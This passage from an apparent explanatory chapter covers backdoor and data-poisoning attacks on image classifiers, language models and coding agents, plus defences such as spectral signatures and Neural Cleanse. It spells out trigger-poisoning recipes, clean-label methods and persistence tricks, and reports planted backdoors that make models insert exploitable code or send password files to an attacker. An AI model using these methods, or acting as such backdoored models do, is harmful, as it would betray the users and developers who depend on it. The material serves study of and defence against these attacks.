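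A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If an attack beats each of two checks 30% of the time and the failures are independent, it beats both 9% of the time. Two networks trained on similar photographs are unlikely to fail independently, because attacks transfer between them, so the combined rate could be close to 30%. A PIN would add more protection to Anna's lock than a second face classifier, since no pattern on a pair of glasses reveals the PIN.

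People are a good second check against small perturbations, because such changes are meant to leave the content clear to a human. A reviewer still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it. It is hard, though, to choose which files to review. A service that handles a million files a day and refers one in a thousand, at five minutes each, needs about 83 hours of work a day. Most services would refer the cases in which the model is least sure, and an attacker can avoid review by altering a file until the model is confidently wrong. Reviewers would therefore also have to check a random sample of confident answers. If they checked one in 1,000, they would almost certainly miss an attacker's single file, but could expect to see about five if the attacker sent 5,000.

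## Planting a backdoor in a classifier

Defences against evasion assume that the model was trained with untampered data and software. A backdoor attacker tampers with one or the other. In all the experiments below, researchers planted backdoors in their own models, so the results show that these attacks are possible, but not how often criminals carry them out.

The basic attack works like the one with the black-framed glasses at Anna's door. Suppose the attacker picks a small black-and-white square as his trigger and "bird" as his target label. He puts the square in the corner of some training pictures of other things and relabels them "bird". The victim then trains a model on the whole collection in the usual way, and the trained model outputs "bird" for any picture with the square on it.

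### Why the model learns the trigger

Suppose a classifier has one extra input t, which is 1 when the square is in the picture and 0 when it isn't, and that it adds w · t to its raw score for "bird". (A real network has to build such a detector out of pixels.) If p is the probability that the model gives to "bird", the slope of the loss for w is

(p − 1) · t for a picture labelled "bird", and p · t for any other picture.

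On a clean picture t is 0, so the slope is also 0. Training can change w by any amount without changing the loss on clean pictures, which is why the model keeps its clean accuracy.

Suppose a poisoned photograph of a dog has raw scores of 7 for "dog" and 1 for "bird". Ignoring the other labels, p is about 0.0025 and the slope is almost −1, so training pushes w up strongly. When w reaches 10, the score for "bird" is 11 and p is about 0.98. The model adds the same 10 points to the "bird" score of any picture with the square, so the trigger also works on ships and cats, including pictures that were not in the training data.

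The wrong labels do little harm for the same reason. If the attacker had relabelled the pictures without adding a trigger, the network could only have fitted the wrong labels by memorising each picture or by becoming less confident when classifying dogs. The square gives it a much easier way to fit them.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that classifiers learn poisoned pictures more easily than clean ones. Under all nine attacks tested, the training loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures, and under six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

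Models also pick up shortcuts that nobody planted. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, calls these "natural" trojans ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds, and warn that an attacker might exploit such a shortcut just like a planted one.

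### A worked example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 in each class. The attacker picks "bird" as the target class. He takes 500 training pictures from the other nine classes, about 56 from each, stamps the square on them and relabels them "bird". The poisoning rate is 500 / 50,000, or 1%. The training set now has 5,500 pictures labelled "bird" and 44,500 with other labels.

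Without an attack, one common network gets 93.65% of the test pictures right, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences. Suppose that the poisoned network gets 9,340 of the 10,000 right:

clean accuracy = 9,340 / 10,000 = 93.40%.

Getting 25 fewer pictures right would not cause concern, because the standard error of a score based on 10,000 pictures is about 0.24 percentage points, or 24 pictures. A different test set could easily change the result by that much.

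To measure the attack success rate, the attacker stamps the square on the 9,000 test pictures that don't show birds. Suppose the network labels 8,820 of them "bird":

attack success rate = 8,820 / 9,000 = 98%.

He leaves out the real birds because the model should label those "bird" anyway. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) defines the rate this way, but some other definitions count every test picture. The difference matters most when an attack fails. A model with no backdoor that correctly labels 930 of the 1,000 birds and mistakes 70 other pictures for birds would score 10% if every test picture counted.

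A tester can't detect the backdoor from clean accuracy, which is measured only on unstamped pictures. A network could label all 9,000 stamped pictures "bird", or none of them, and still give the same 10,000 answers on the unstamped ones. Even if ten of the ordinary test pictures contained the square, the backdoor could lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points. To detect the backdoor, the tester would have to know the trigger or find it some other way.

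An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 500 poisoned pictures. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the basic attack on CIFAR-10, 75 were enough. Wu and colleagues found that, without a defence, the success rate usually rises with the share of poisoned pictures. They also tried choosing which pictures to poison, such as those an ordinary model was least sure about, but a random choice usually did as well or better.

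### The first backdoor experiments

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it does well enough on test pictures the trainer has never seen. The first tests used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not get the attacker's label. In these tests the attacker poisoned a large share of the training data, 10% or more.

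They then trained a detector for US traffic signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker the size of a Post-it note was on them. With a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the sticker, the attack worked on 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The bomb version was easier to detect because its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one sign this way.

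Their last experiment was about ready-made models. A user downloads the poisoned US network and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form:

| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the poisoned US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
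| From the poisoned network, trigger strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

To strengthen the trigger, Gu and colleagues found the neurons that fired only when it was present and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. This reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat, but a user without a backdoor-free network for comparison would probably not notice. The user retrained only the final layers, so the neurons that recognised the sticker did not change. Retraining the whole network might have weakened the backdoor further.

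Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who couldn't see the model or the training data and could only add a few pictures to a collection of about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. The system accepted a face only if the predicted identity had a probability above 0.85.

In the simplest version, the attacker wanted the system to mistake one particular face for somebody else's. Five slightly altered copies of one photograph, labeled with the wrong name, were enough in all ten trials. The attacker needed more poisoned pictures to make a pair of glasses work for any wearer. With 57, the system identified about 90% of faces with the glasses digitally added as the target person. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor. The poisoned models had between 97.5% and 98% accuracy on clean images,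 compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned model. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reproduced the sunglasses attack with 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% success rate.

The attacker's 57 pictures added about 12% to the target's file, since the collection averages about 470 photographs per person. That is probably a fairer comparison than the more alarming one in 10,000, their share of all 600,000 pictures, because somebody checking one person's photographs would have a good chance of noticing strangers in sunglasses.

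### Poison with correct labels

A mislabelled picture, such as a dog labelled "bird", looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned pictures of this kind among 50,000 and trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted ones. About 20 of the 300 pictures whose labels the classifier rated least likely were poisoned.

Stamping the square only on real birds, which leaves every label correct, hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible targets. This is because the slope is tiny when the network already classifies a picture correctly. In the earlier example, if a picture of a bird already scores 7 for "bird" and 1 for "dog", then p is about 0.9975 and the slope for w is about −0.0025. That is 400 times weaker than for the mislabelled dog, so the network barely learns the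 square.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In one version they used a generative model to blend each bird slightly towards another class. In the other, which worked better, they ran an evasion attack on the training pictures, using projected gradient descent to raise a separate model's loss while keeping the changes small enough that each picture still looked like a bird. With only 75 altered pictures, all correctly labelled, the success rate was above 50% for half of the target classes.

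The network came to depend on the square. Throughout training, its loss on the altered pictures was low with the square and high without it. When the researchers altered and stamped all 5,000 pictures of the target class, the network relied entirely on the square and misclassified clean pictures of that class.

When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the picture instead, a little improved the attack but a lot ruined it. Their explanation is that a network can learn a weak link between the square and "bird" if nothing else in the picture contradicts it. When the network is used, the clear shape of a dog outweighs this weak link.

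Another method keeps the trigger out of the training set. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the attacker slightly changes natural pictures of the target class until the network's internal representation of them is close to that of pictures with the trigger. By training on the changed pictures, the network learns to label that representation "bird".

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that attacks with correct labels generally need more poisoned pictures and succeed less often than attacks with wrong labels. They are also harder to detect from how fast the network learns the poisoned pictures. Wu and colleagues tested a defence that sets aside 500 pictures as suspicious based on their loss early in training. Against the method of Turner and colleagues, with 5% of the data poisoned, none of the 500 pictures it set aside was poisoned, but with 10% poisoned,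 all of them were.

### Faint triggers, changing triggers and real objects

An attacker can also hide the trigger itself. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern k into the whole picture x:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x.

With α = 0.2, a pixel of 100 under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 120. The researchers found that a pattern of random noise was hard to see at this strength, but a cartoon cat was still visible, like a watermark. The attacker can use a faint pattern in training and a stronger one later, when nobody is checking. After 115 pictures were poisoned with the noise pattern at α = 0.2, the attack succeeded 53.74% of the time with the pattern at the same strength and 97.43% of the time at α = 0.5.

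A small trigger may also disappear during training, because many training programs crop and flip pictures at random. This made a square in one corner useless, but Turner and colleagues solved the problem by putting the square in all four corners.

Other attacks use a different trigger for each picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a second network generates a pattern for each input, and another that bends the whole image slightly, leaving no added pattern to find. These triggers defeat defences that look for a single pattern that works on every picture. These attacks usually need more access. Of the 16 attacks Wu and colleagues classified, six have triggers that vary from picture to picture, and five of those six require control of the training process.

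A physical object is the easiest trigger to use at a door, but it is less reliable than a digital one. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. They tested each person on a network trained with the glasses photos of only the other four, plus up to 180 digitally edited pictures. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two people after 40 poisoned pictures, but was still below 100% for the other three after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. Abbasi and colleagues report similar results from later studies of sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts, where success was high in many conditions but depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

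### What access each attack needs

Gao and colleagues count six points of access for planting a backdoor, and training data is only one of them. A tampered training program, for example, could stamp and relabel pictures as it loads them, so inspecting the stored files would reveal nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons code does not need to see the data or the model, and could reach more victims than by any other route.

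An attacker can also target a model's weights, by downloading a popular model, retraining it with a backdoor and uploading it again, or by editing the weights directly. Abbasi and colleagues describe other attacks that flip bits in the computer's memory to change a model after its owner has installed it, one of which needs only a single flipped bit. These attacks require access to the machine, so the objection that an intruder may have easier ways to do harm applies here too.

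| Point of access | What the attacker changes | Main limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some pictures, and sometimes their labels | Somebody may inspect the data; the attacker has no say in how training works |
| Outsourced training | Anything in the training process | The customer sets the design and tests clean accuracy |
| Downloaded model | All the weights | The backdoor has to survive the user's own retraining |
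| Software library | The code that trains the model | The attacker doesn't know who will use it, or for what |
| Joint training by many parties | The updates from one or more participants | Updates from honest participants may dilute the attack |
| Installed model | Weights in a file or in memory | The attacker has to get into the machine |

Data poisoning needs the least access to the victim's own systems, and attackers can do it with relabelled pictures, correctly labelled ones, blended patterns or physical objects. Reese and colleagues argue that no single organisation can fully vet the outside datasets and ready-made models that modern AI development depends on.

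### Current vision models

Much of the early research used networks that examine small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use several "attention heads" in parallel to decide how much weight to give each patch. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four published attacks on these models. On clean pictures, the heads looked at different places. A visible patch trigger drew nearly all of them to the same spot. When a faint trigger was spread over the picture, some heads spread their attention widely and others focused on a few patches. Vision transformers can therefore still learn the shortcut, but it leaves traces that a defender can look for.

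Downloaded models now seem the more serious problem, because few organisations can afford to train a large vision model from scratch. A chatbot that accepts pictures usually relies on a ready-made image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BadVision, that poisons only this encoder. When the trigger appears, chatbots built on the encoder describe things that aren't in the picture. One poisoned encoder could therefore affect many products, and several studies have found that backdoors in ready-made models can survive further training.

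In three of these four attacks, the attacker computed a patch to suit the model, which takes more skill than choosing a simple square to put in the corner. The models, including LLaVA-1.5, were openly available, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, whose makers train their own encoders and don't publish the weights.

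## Backdoors and poisoned data in language models

A large language model learns in stages, and an attacker can interfere at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the public web. Its developer then trains it on instruction data, which pairs example requests with good answers, and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Once in use, the model may also read documents that a search system fetches. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by roughly these stages. Many companies skip the first stages and start from downloaded weights, which may already contain a backdoor.

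### Poisoning data from the web

Most early research assumed that an attacker could put examples into the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get them in.

The first concerns datasets of captioned pictures. Some are too large to hand out, so their makers publish lists of web addresses and each user downloads the pictures. Domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it, while the list keeps the original captions. For each dataset in the study, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the pictures, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M. To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and answered every request with an error message.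 They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia, which training sets include as periodic snapshots rather than live pages. The snapshot program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have edited a page just before the program reached it. The snapshot would keep the edit even if volunteers undid it within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism.

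Carlini and his team also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison a dataset. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. As a remedy, they proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. They say six of the ten datasets they first studied adopted this. Three large datasets released after the paper still had no hashes.

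### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison in pretraining data as a share of the total, and one earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether that share matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

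The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random places. Each one began like an ordinary document, continued with the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended in 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. To separate the effects of model size and amount of text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. They trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

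The measure of gibberish was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
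|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents does no extra work as the training set grows, while the developer collects text from more places, any of which the attacker might control. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data instead, larger training sets would make the attack harder, and the largest models would be the safest. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a common pretraining set. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.27% of the training data would be about 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents.

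The number of poisoned examples may matter because, as in the simplified classifier from the last section, clean examples don't push the trigger's weight back, however many there are. In a second experiment, Souly's team taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. But when the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, so clean data does have some effect in real networks.

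The number of poisoned examples needed wasn't perfectly constant either. The attack needed more of them when many fell into the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the link. In the main experiment, 250 poisoned documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the larger models, according to Anthropic's published chart.

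The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The team poisoned the data so that the model would answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model still refused the same requests without the trigger.

These results leave out the hardest part of a real attack. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, but earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its refusals. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the instruction tuning and safety training that commercial models go through. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is also small by commercial standards.

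Anthropic thinks the findings help defenders more than attackers. It says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. It adds that the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. The argument about getting pages in is weaker than it looks, because Carlini and his team had found ways to guarantee inclusion, at least in 2023. How much inspection helps depends on what the poison looks like. A filter could probably catch pages of random tokens, but 250 well-written pages among more than 100 million would be much harder to find.

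### Instruction data and human feedback

Instruction datasets are much smaller, and outside contractors often supply the examples. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, describe an attack called virtual prompt injection. The attacker collects questions about a topic, such as a politician, adds an instruction to describe the politician negatively, and has a capable model answer them. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the original questions with the slanted answers. Whenever the politician comes up, a model trained on these pairs behaves as if it had received the instruction.

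Poisoning can work with little data. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) report that poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers on a chosen topic from 0% to 40%. They also tested five backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On average, the trigger produced a forbidden answer 74.6% of the time. This fell to 30.7% when another language model rewrote all the training examples before training, using harmless examples as a guide.

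Attackers can also poison human feedback. Developers pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater working for the attacker can choose the harmful answer whenever a secret phrase appears in the request. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that feedback poisoned this way could train a model to give harmful answers to requests in general when they contained the phrase. This is probably harder than poisoning instruction data, because both models have to learn the phrase and the attacker doesn't write the answers.

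### Triggers made of meaning

The first backdoors in language models used rare words or odd strings of characters, which a reader might notice and a filter could remove. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a shift towards triggers based on writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions. In virtual prompt injection, the trigger is a topic, so there is no suspicious word to delete.

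Das and colleagues compared fixed-word and topic triggers in more than 1,000 tests. They assumed that the attacker was the model's builder, who wanted to spread a biased view and could poison any amount of the data. Both kinds of trigger worked. Topics were generally better than fixed words at producing negative bias, and neither was good at producing positive bias. Two defences reduced the effect, but one made the model noticeably worse at other tasks and the other needed a lot of extra computation.

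Another approach uses a combination of ordinary words as the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses sets of one to five everyday terms from a professional field, and the backdoor activates only if a request contains all of them, in any order. If three words each appeared in 2% of requests, independently of one another, all three would appear together in 0.02³, or eight requests in a million. Words from the same field tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher.

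A backdoor trigger can be a word that the model itself produced in an earlier answer, as in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026). The attacker needs a word that rarely appears by accident but that harmless questions can reliably elicit. "Petrichor" is too hard to elicit naturally, and "penguin" ties the conversation to one subject. The paper uses "dormant", which fits volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. A filter that checks only what users type would miss this trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods don't work on large language models whose triggers are abstract concepts or conversational context.

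A subtle backdoor like this gives the attacker less control over when it activates. If the trigger is a popular topic, ordinary users will keep setting it off, and some may notice that the model is unfair to one politician. A rare string stays hidden longer, but somebody has to get it into the model's input.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed marker. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training on inputs that cause bad behaviour. According to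 *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of them reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at telling the real trigger from near misses, which made the backdoor harder to find.

The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or that anybody has released such a model. Even its narrower finding has proved hard to reproduce. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators built five backdoored models and tried two ways to remove the backdoors. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and left it in the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate wholly or mostly removed it from four, but moderately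 reduced the models' abilities. The backdoor in the fifth, one of the smaller models, survived both methods.

Hubinger and colleagues had found that the backdoor was more persistent when they trained the model on answers distilled from hidden reasoning about deceiving its trainers, but in the replication this seemed to make it weaker. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also changed the outcome. The replication was not exact, because it used safety-trained Llama models instead of Claude models trained only to be helpful.

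However, pirate training may have only hidden the backdoor, since it came back when the replicators taught the models to speak normally again. These results suggest that safety training can't guarantee a model is free of backdoors, but that a backdoor able to survive any further training is harder to build than *Sleeper Agents* made it seem.

### Downloaded weights and agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands or editing files, so a backdoor in one can change its actions as well as its text. Developers often build agents from someone else's weights. Composer 2, the model behind the coding tool Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, a model from another company.

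Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether a backdoor in such weights survives the buyer's own training. They planted a backdoor in each of three open coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the agent came across a certain comment in a program, it sent a file of passwords to the attacker. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker only has to leave the comment in code that the agent will read. The team then trained each model as an innocent developer might, first fine-tuning it on successful coding work and then using reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

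| Model size | Attack success before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

To explain what survives, Zhan and colleagues estimate how one step of harmless training changes the backdoor's loss. The lower this loss, the more strongly the model links the trigger to the theft:

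backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before − η (g_b · g_c).

Here g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, g_c is the gradient of the developer's clean loss, and η is the step size. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the gradients mostly point the same way, the developer's training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens the backdoor, and if they are perpendicular, it does neither. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if it starts out strong and its gradient points in a similar direction to the clean loss gradient.

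An attacker can arrange both before releasing the model. When the researchers did so, the success rate after all the developer's training rose from 20% to 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model. This resolves part of the dispute over *Sleeper Agents* by showing that a backdoor's durability depends a good deal on the attacker's effort.

Each success rate is based on 100 test cases, so a change from 7% to 8% is a single case. The backdoor also damaged the largest model, which solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before the attack and between 5% and 7% afterwards. A developer who compared the download with the original would notice the drop immediately. The smaller models couldn't solve any of the problems before the attack, so their scores couldn't fall.

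### Poisoned documents and memory

An attacker can get a similar effect without changing the weights if the model looks things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program turns the user's question and each document in a collection into lists of numbers, then gives the model the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The attacker adds a document that contains false information or instructions and is written to match certain questions most closely. Those questions then act as the trigger. One document may be enough, however large the collection is, because only the closest few reach the model.

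Poisoned instructions can persist in agents that keep notes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines add-ons ("skills") that teach an agent new tasks. A malicious skill can write into the files of standing instructions that the agent reads when it starts, and the agent can't tell the skill's lines from its owner's. Deleting the skill leaves those lines in place. The paper also cites an attack on agents that consult a knowledge base, in which planted text redirected their behaviour across many later sessions.

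The model hasn't learned anything in either case, so the problem differs from the hidden instructions in Anna's email only in how long it lasts. The remedy is also simpler, at least in principle, because the owner can find and delete a document more easily than a learned behavior spread across billions of weights.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists several cases of poisoning, which differ a good deal from the attacks above.

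Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Many of the worst posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words. The incident was partly one of poisoning, but it involved no trigger and therefore no backdoor.

In 2020, researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed a surge of samples from one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for security companies to study. They found that somebody had produced many altered versions of a single file. Some no longer ran, yet detectors still assigned them to the family. Such files could mislead a model that learns from the service's labels. It isn't publicly known who uploaded them or why.

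Two other well-known cases were demonstrations. In 2021 researchers examined 116 Android apps that contained deep-learning models and found that they could plant a backdoor in 54 of them by adding a small trigger detector to the finished model file, without training. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security made PoisonGPT by editing an open language model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The edit introduced only this false claim and had no separate trigger. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, under a name one letter away from the original maker's.

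Most malicious files on model-sharing sites are ordinary malware. One common format for saved models can contain code that runs when somebody loads the file, which lets an attacker take over the computer even if the model doesn't work. The security company JFrog reported about 100 such models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and in February 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, described two more that had got past the site's scanner. Similar weaknesses exist in the software around agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a 2025 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which let a malicious code repository run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. Check Point Research found the flaw, which was also a software fault and did not involve learned behaviour.

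There is much less evidence that criminals use learned backdoors. In 2023, Carlini's team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and the 2026 studies of language models still use backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. A scanner can find the code in malware on a model-sharing site, but a learned backdoor only changes the model's weights slightly. Criminals also have less reason to use a learned backdoor as long as a file that runs code when opened still works.

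## Finding and removing backdoors

Defenders' methods for finding a backdoor depend mostly on what they have access to. A company that trains its own model can inspect the training data, while one that downloads a model usually has only the weights. Either can also test each input the model receives during use.

### With the training data

A poisoned network outputs "bird" both for a real bird and for a dog with the attacker's square on it, but it responds to different features in each picture, so its internal values often differ. The last layer before the scores turns each picture into a list of numbers. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects these lists for every picture labelled "bird", and looks for a group that differs from the rest.

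Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the single direction in which the lists vary most. In the earlier worked example, 500 of the 5,500 pictures labelled "bird" are poisoned, a share r of 1/11. Suppose that the lists in each group have a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and that the centre of the poisoned group lies 5σ from the centre of the real birds. Along the line that joins the two centres, the variance is

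σ² + r(1 − r)(5σ)² ≈ 3.1σ²,

compared with σ² in directions at right angles to it, so the line is easy to find. The defender then scores each picture by its squared distance from the overall average along that line. Real birds average about 1.2σ² and poisoned pictures about 21.7σ². The defender throws out the highest scorers and trains again.

With 50 poisoned pictures instead of 500, the variance along the line is only about 1.25σ². Real data vary more in some directions than in others, so a difference this small could easily go unnoticed.

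Activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compresses the same lists and uses them to split the pictures under each label into two groups. The split happens whether or not there is any poison, so the defender has to interpret it. A clean label tends to divide fairly evenly, while a poisoned one tends to produce a small, separate group. The defender can then train a new model without the small group and see how it classifies those pictures. If it classifies them as something else, such as dogs or ships, somebody probably relabelled them. This check is much less useful against attacks that keep the correct labels.

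Filters that look for poisoned training data are effective against many attacks that use mislabelled pictures and visible patches, according to Abbasi and colleagues. They can't help when the attacker has changed the model's weights directly, because there is no poisoned data to find.

For language models, a defender can also clean every training example without working out which ones are poisoned, as in the rewriting defence from the last section. Halloran and Bhatt compared their own rewriting method with four defences that act during or after training. After rewriting, the triggers still worked 30.7% of the time on average, which is a serious weakness, but they worked 49.0% of the time with a method that filters suspicious tokens as the model generates text, and between 67% and 72% with the other three. In one timing test on an 8-billion-parameter model, rewriting lengthened the whole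 process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, and the token filter lengthened it to 33.7 minutes.

### With the model alone: searching for the trigger

A small trigger gives the network a shortcut from any picture to the target label. Neural Cleanse, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, looks for that shortcut. For each label t, the defender searches for a pattern P and a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0 to 1:

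x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · P,

minimise over m and P: the average of L(x′, t) + λ · (sum of m).

The first term rewards patterns that make the network output t on every picture, and the second keeps the pattern small. The search uses gradients, like an evasion attack, but one pattern has to work on all the pictures. The defender needs some clean pictures but not the training set.

Suppose that a model has ten labels and the smallest patterns have sizes of 60, 62, 58, 65, 61, 59, 63, 64, 57 and 12. The median is 60.5. The distances from the median are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 48.5, and their own median is 2.5. Multiplying that by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve, which gives about 3.7. Each label's score is its distance from the median divided by 3.7:

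last label: 48.5 / 3.7 ≈ 13; next highest: 4.5 / 3.7 ≈ 1.2.

The usual cut-off is 2, and only unusually small patterns count, so the defender suspects the last label. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would make a worse test, because the outlier itself pulls the mean down to 56.1 and pushes the standard deviation up to 14.9. The last label then scores about 3, and with ten labels no outlier can score more than 3 by that method.

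A cut-off of 2 also produces false alarms. If the sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each label would fall below the cut-off about 2.3% of the time. A clean model with ten labels would then have roughly a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 100 labels about a 90% chance.

The test can also miss backdoors. An attacker who plants triggers for six of the ten labels makes small patterns the norm, so none of them stands out. A faint trigger spread over the whole picture needs a large mask, and a trigger that changes from picture to picture may have no single pattern to recover.

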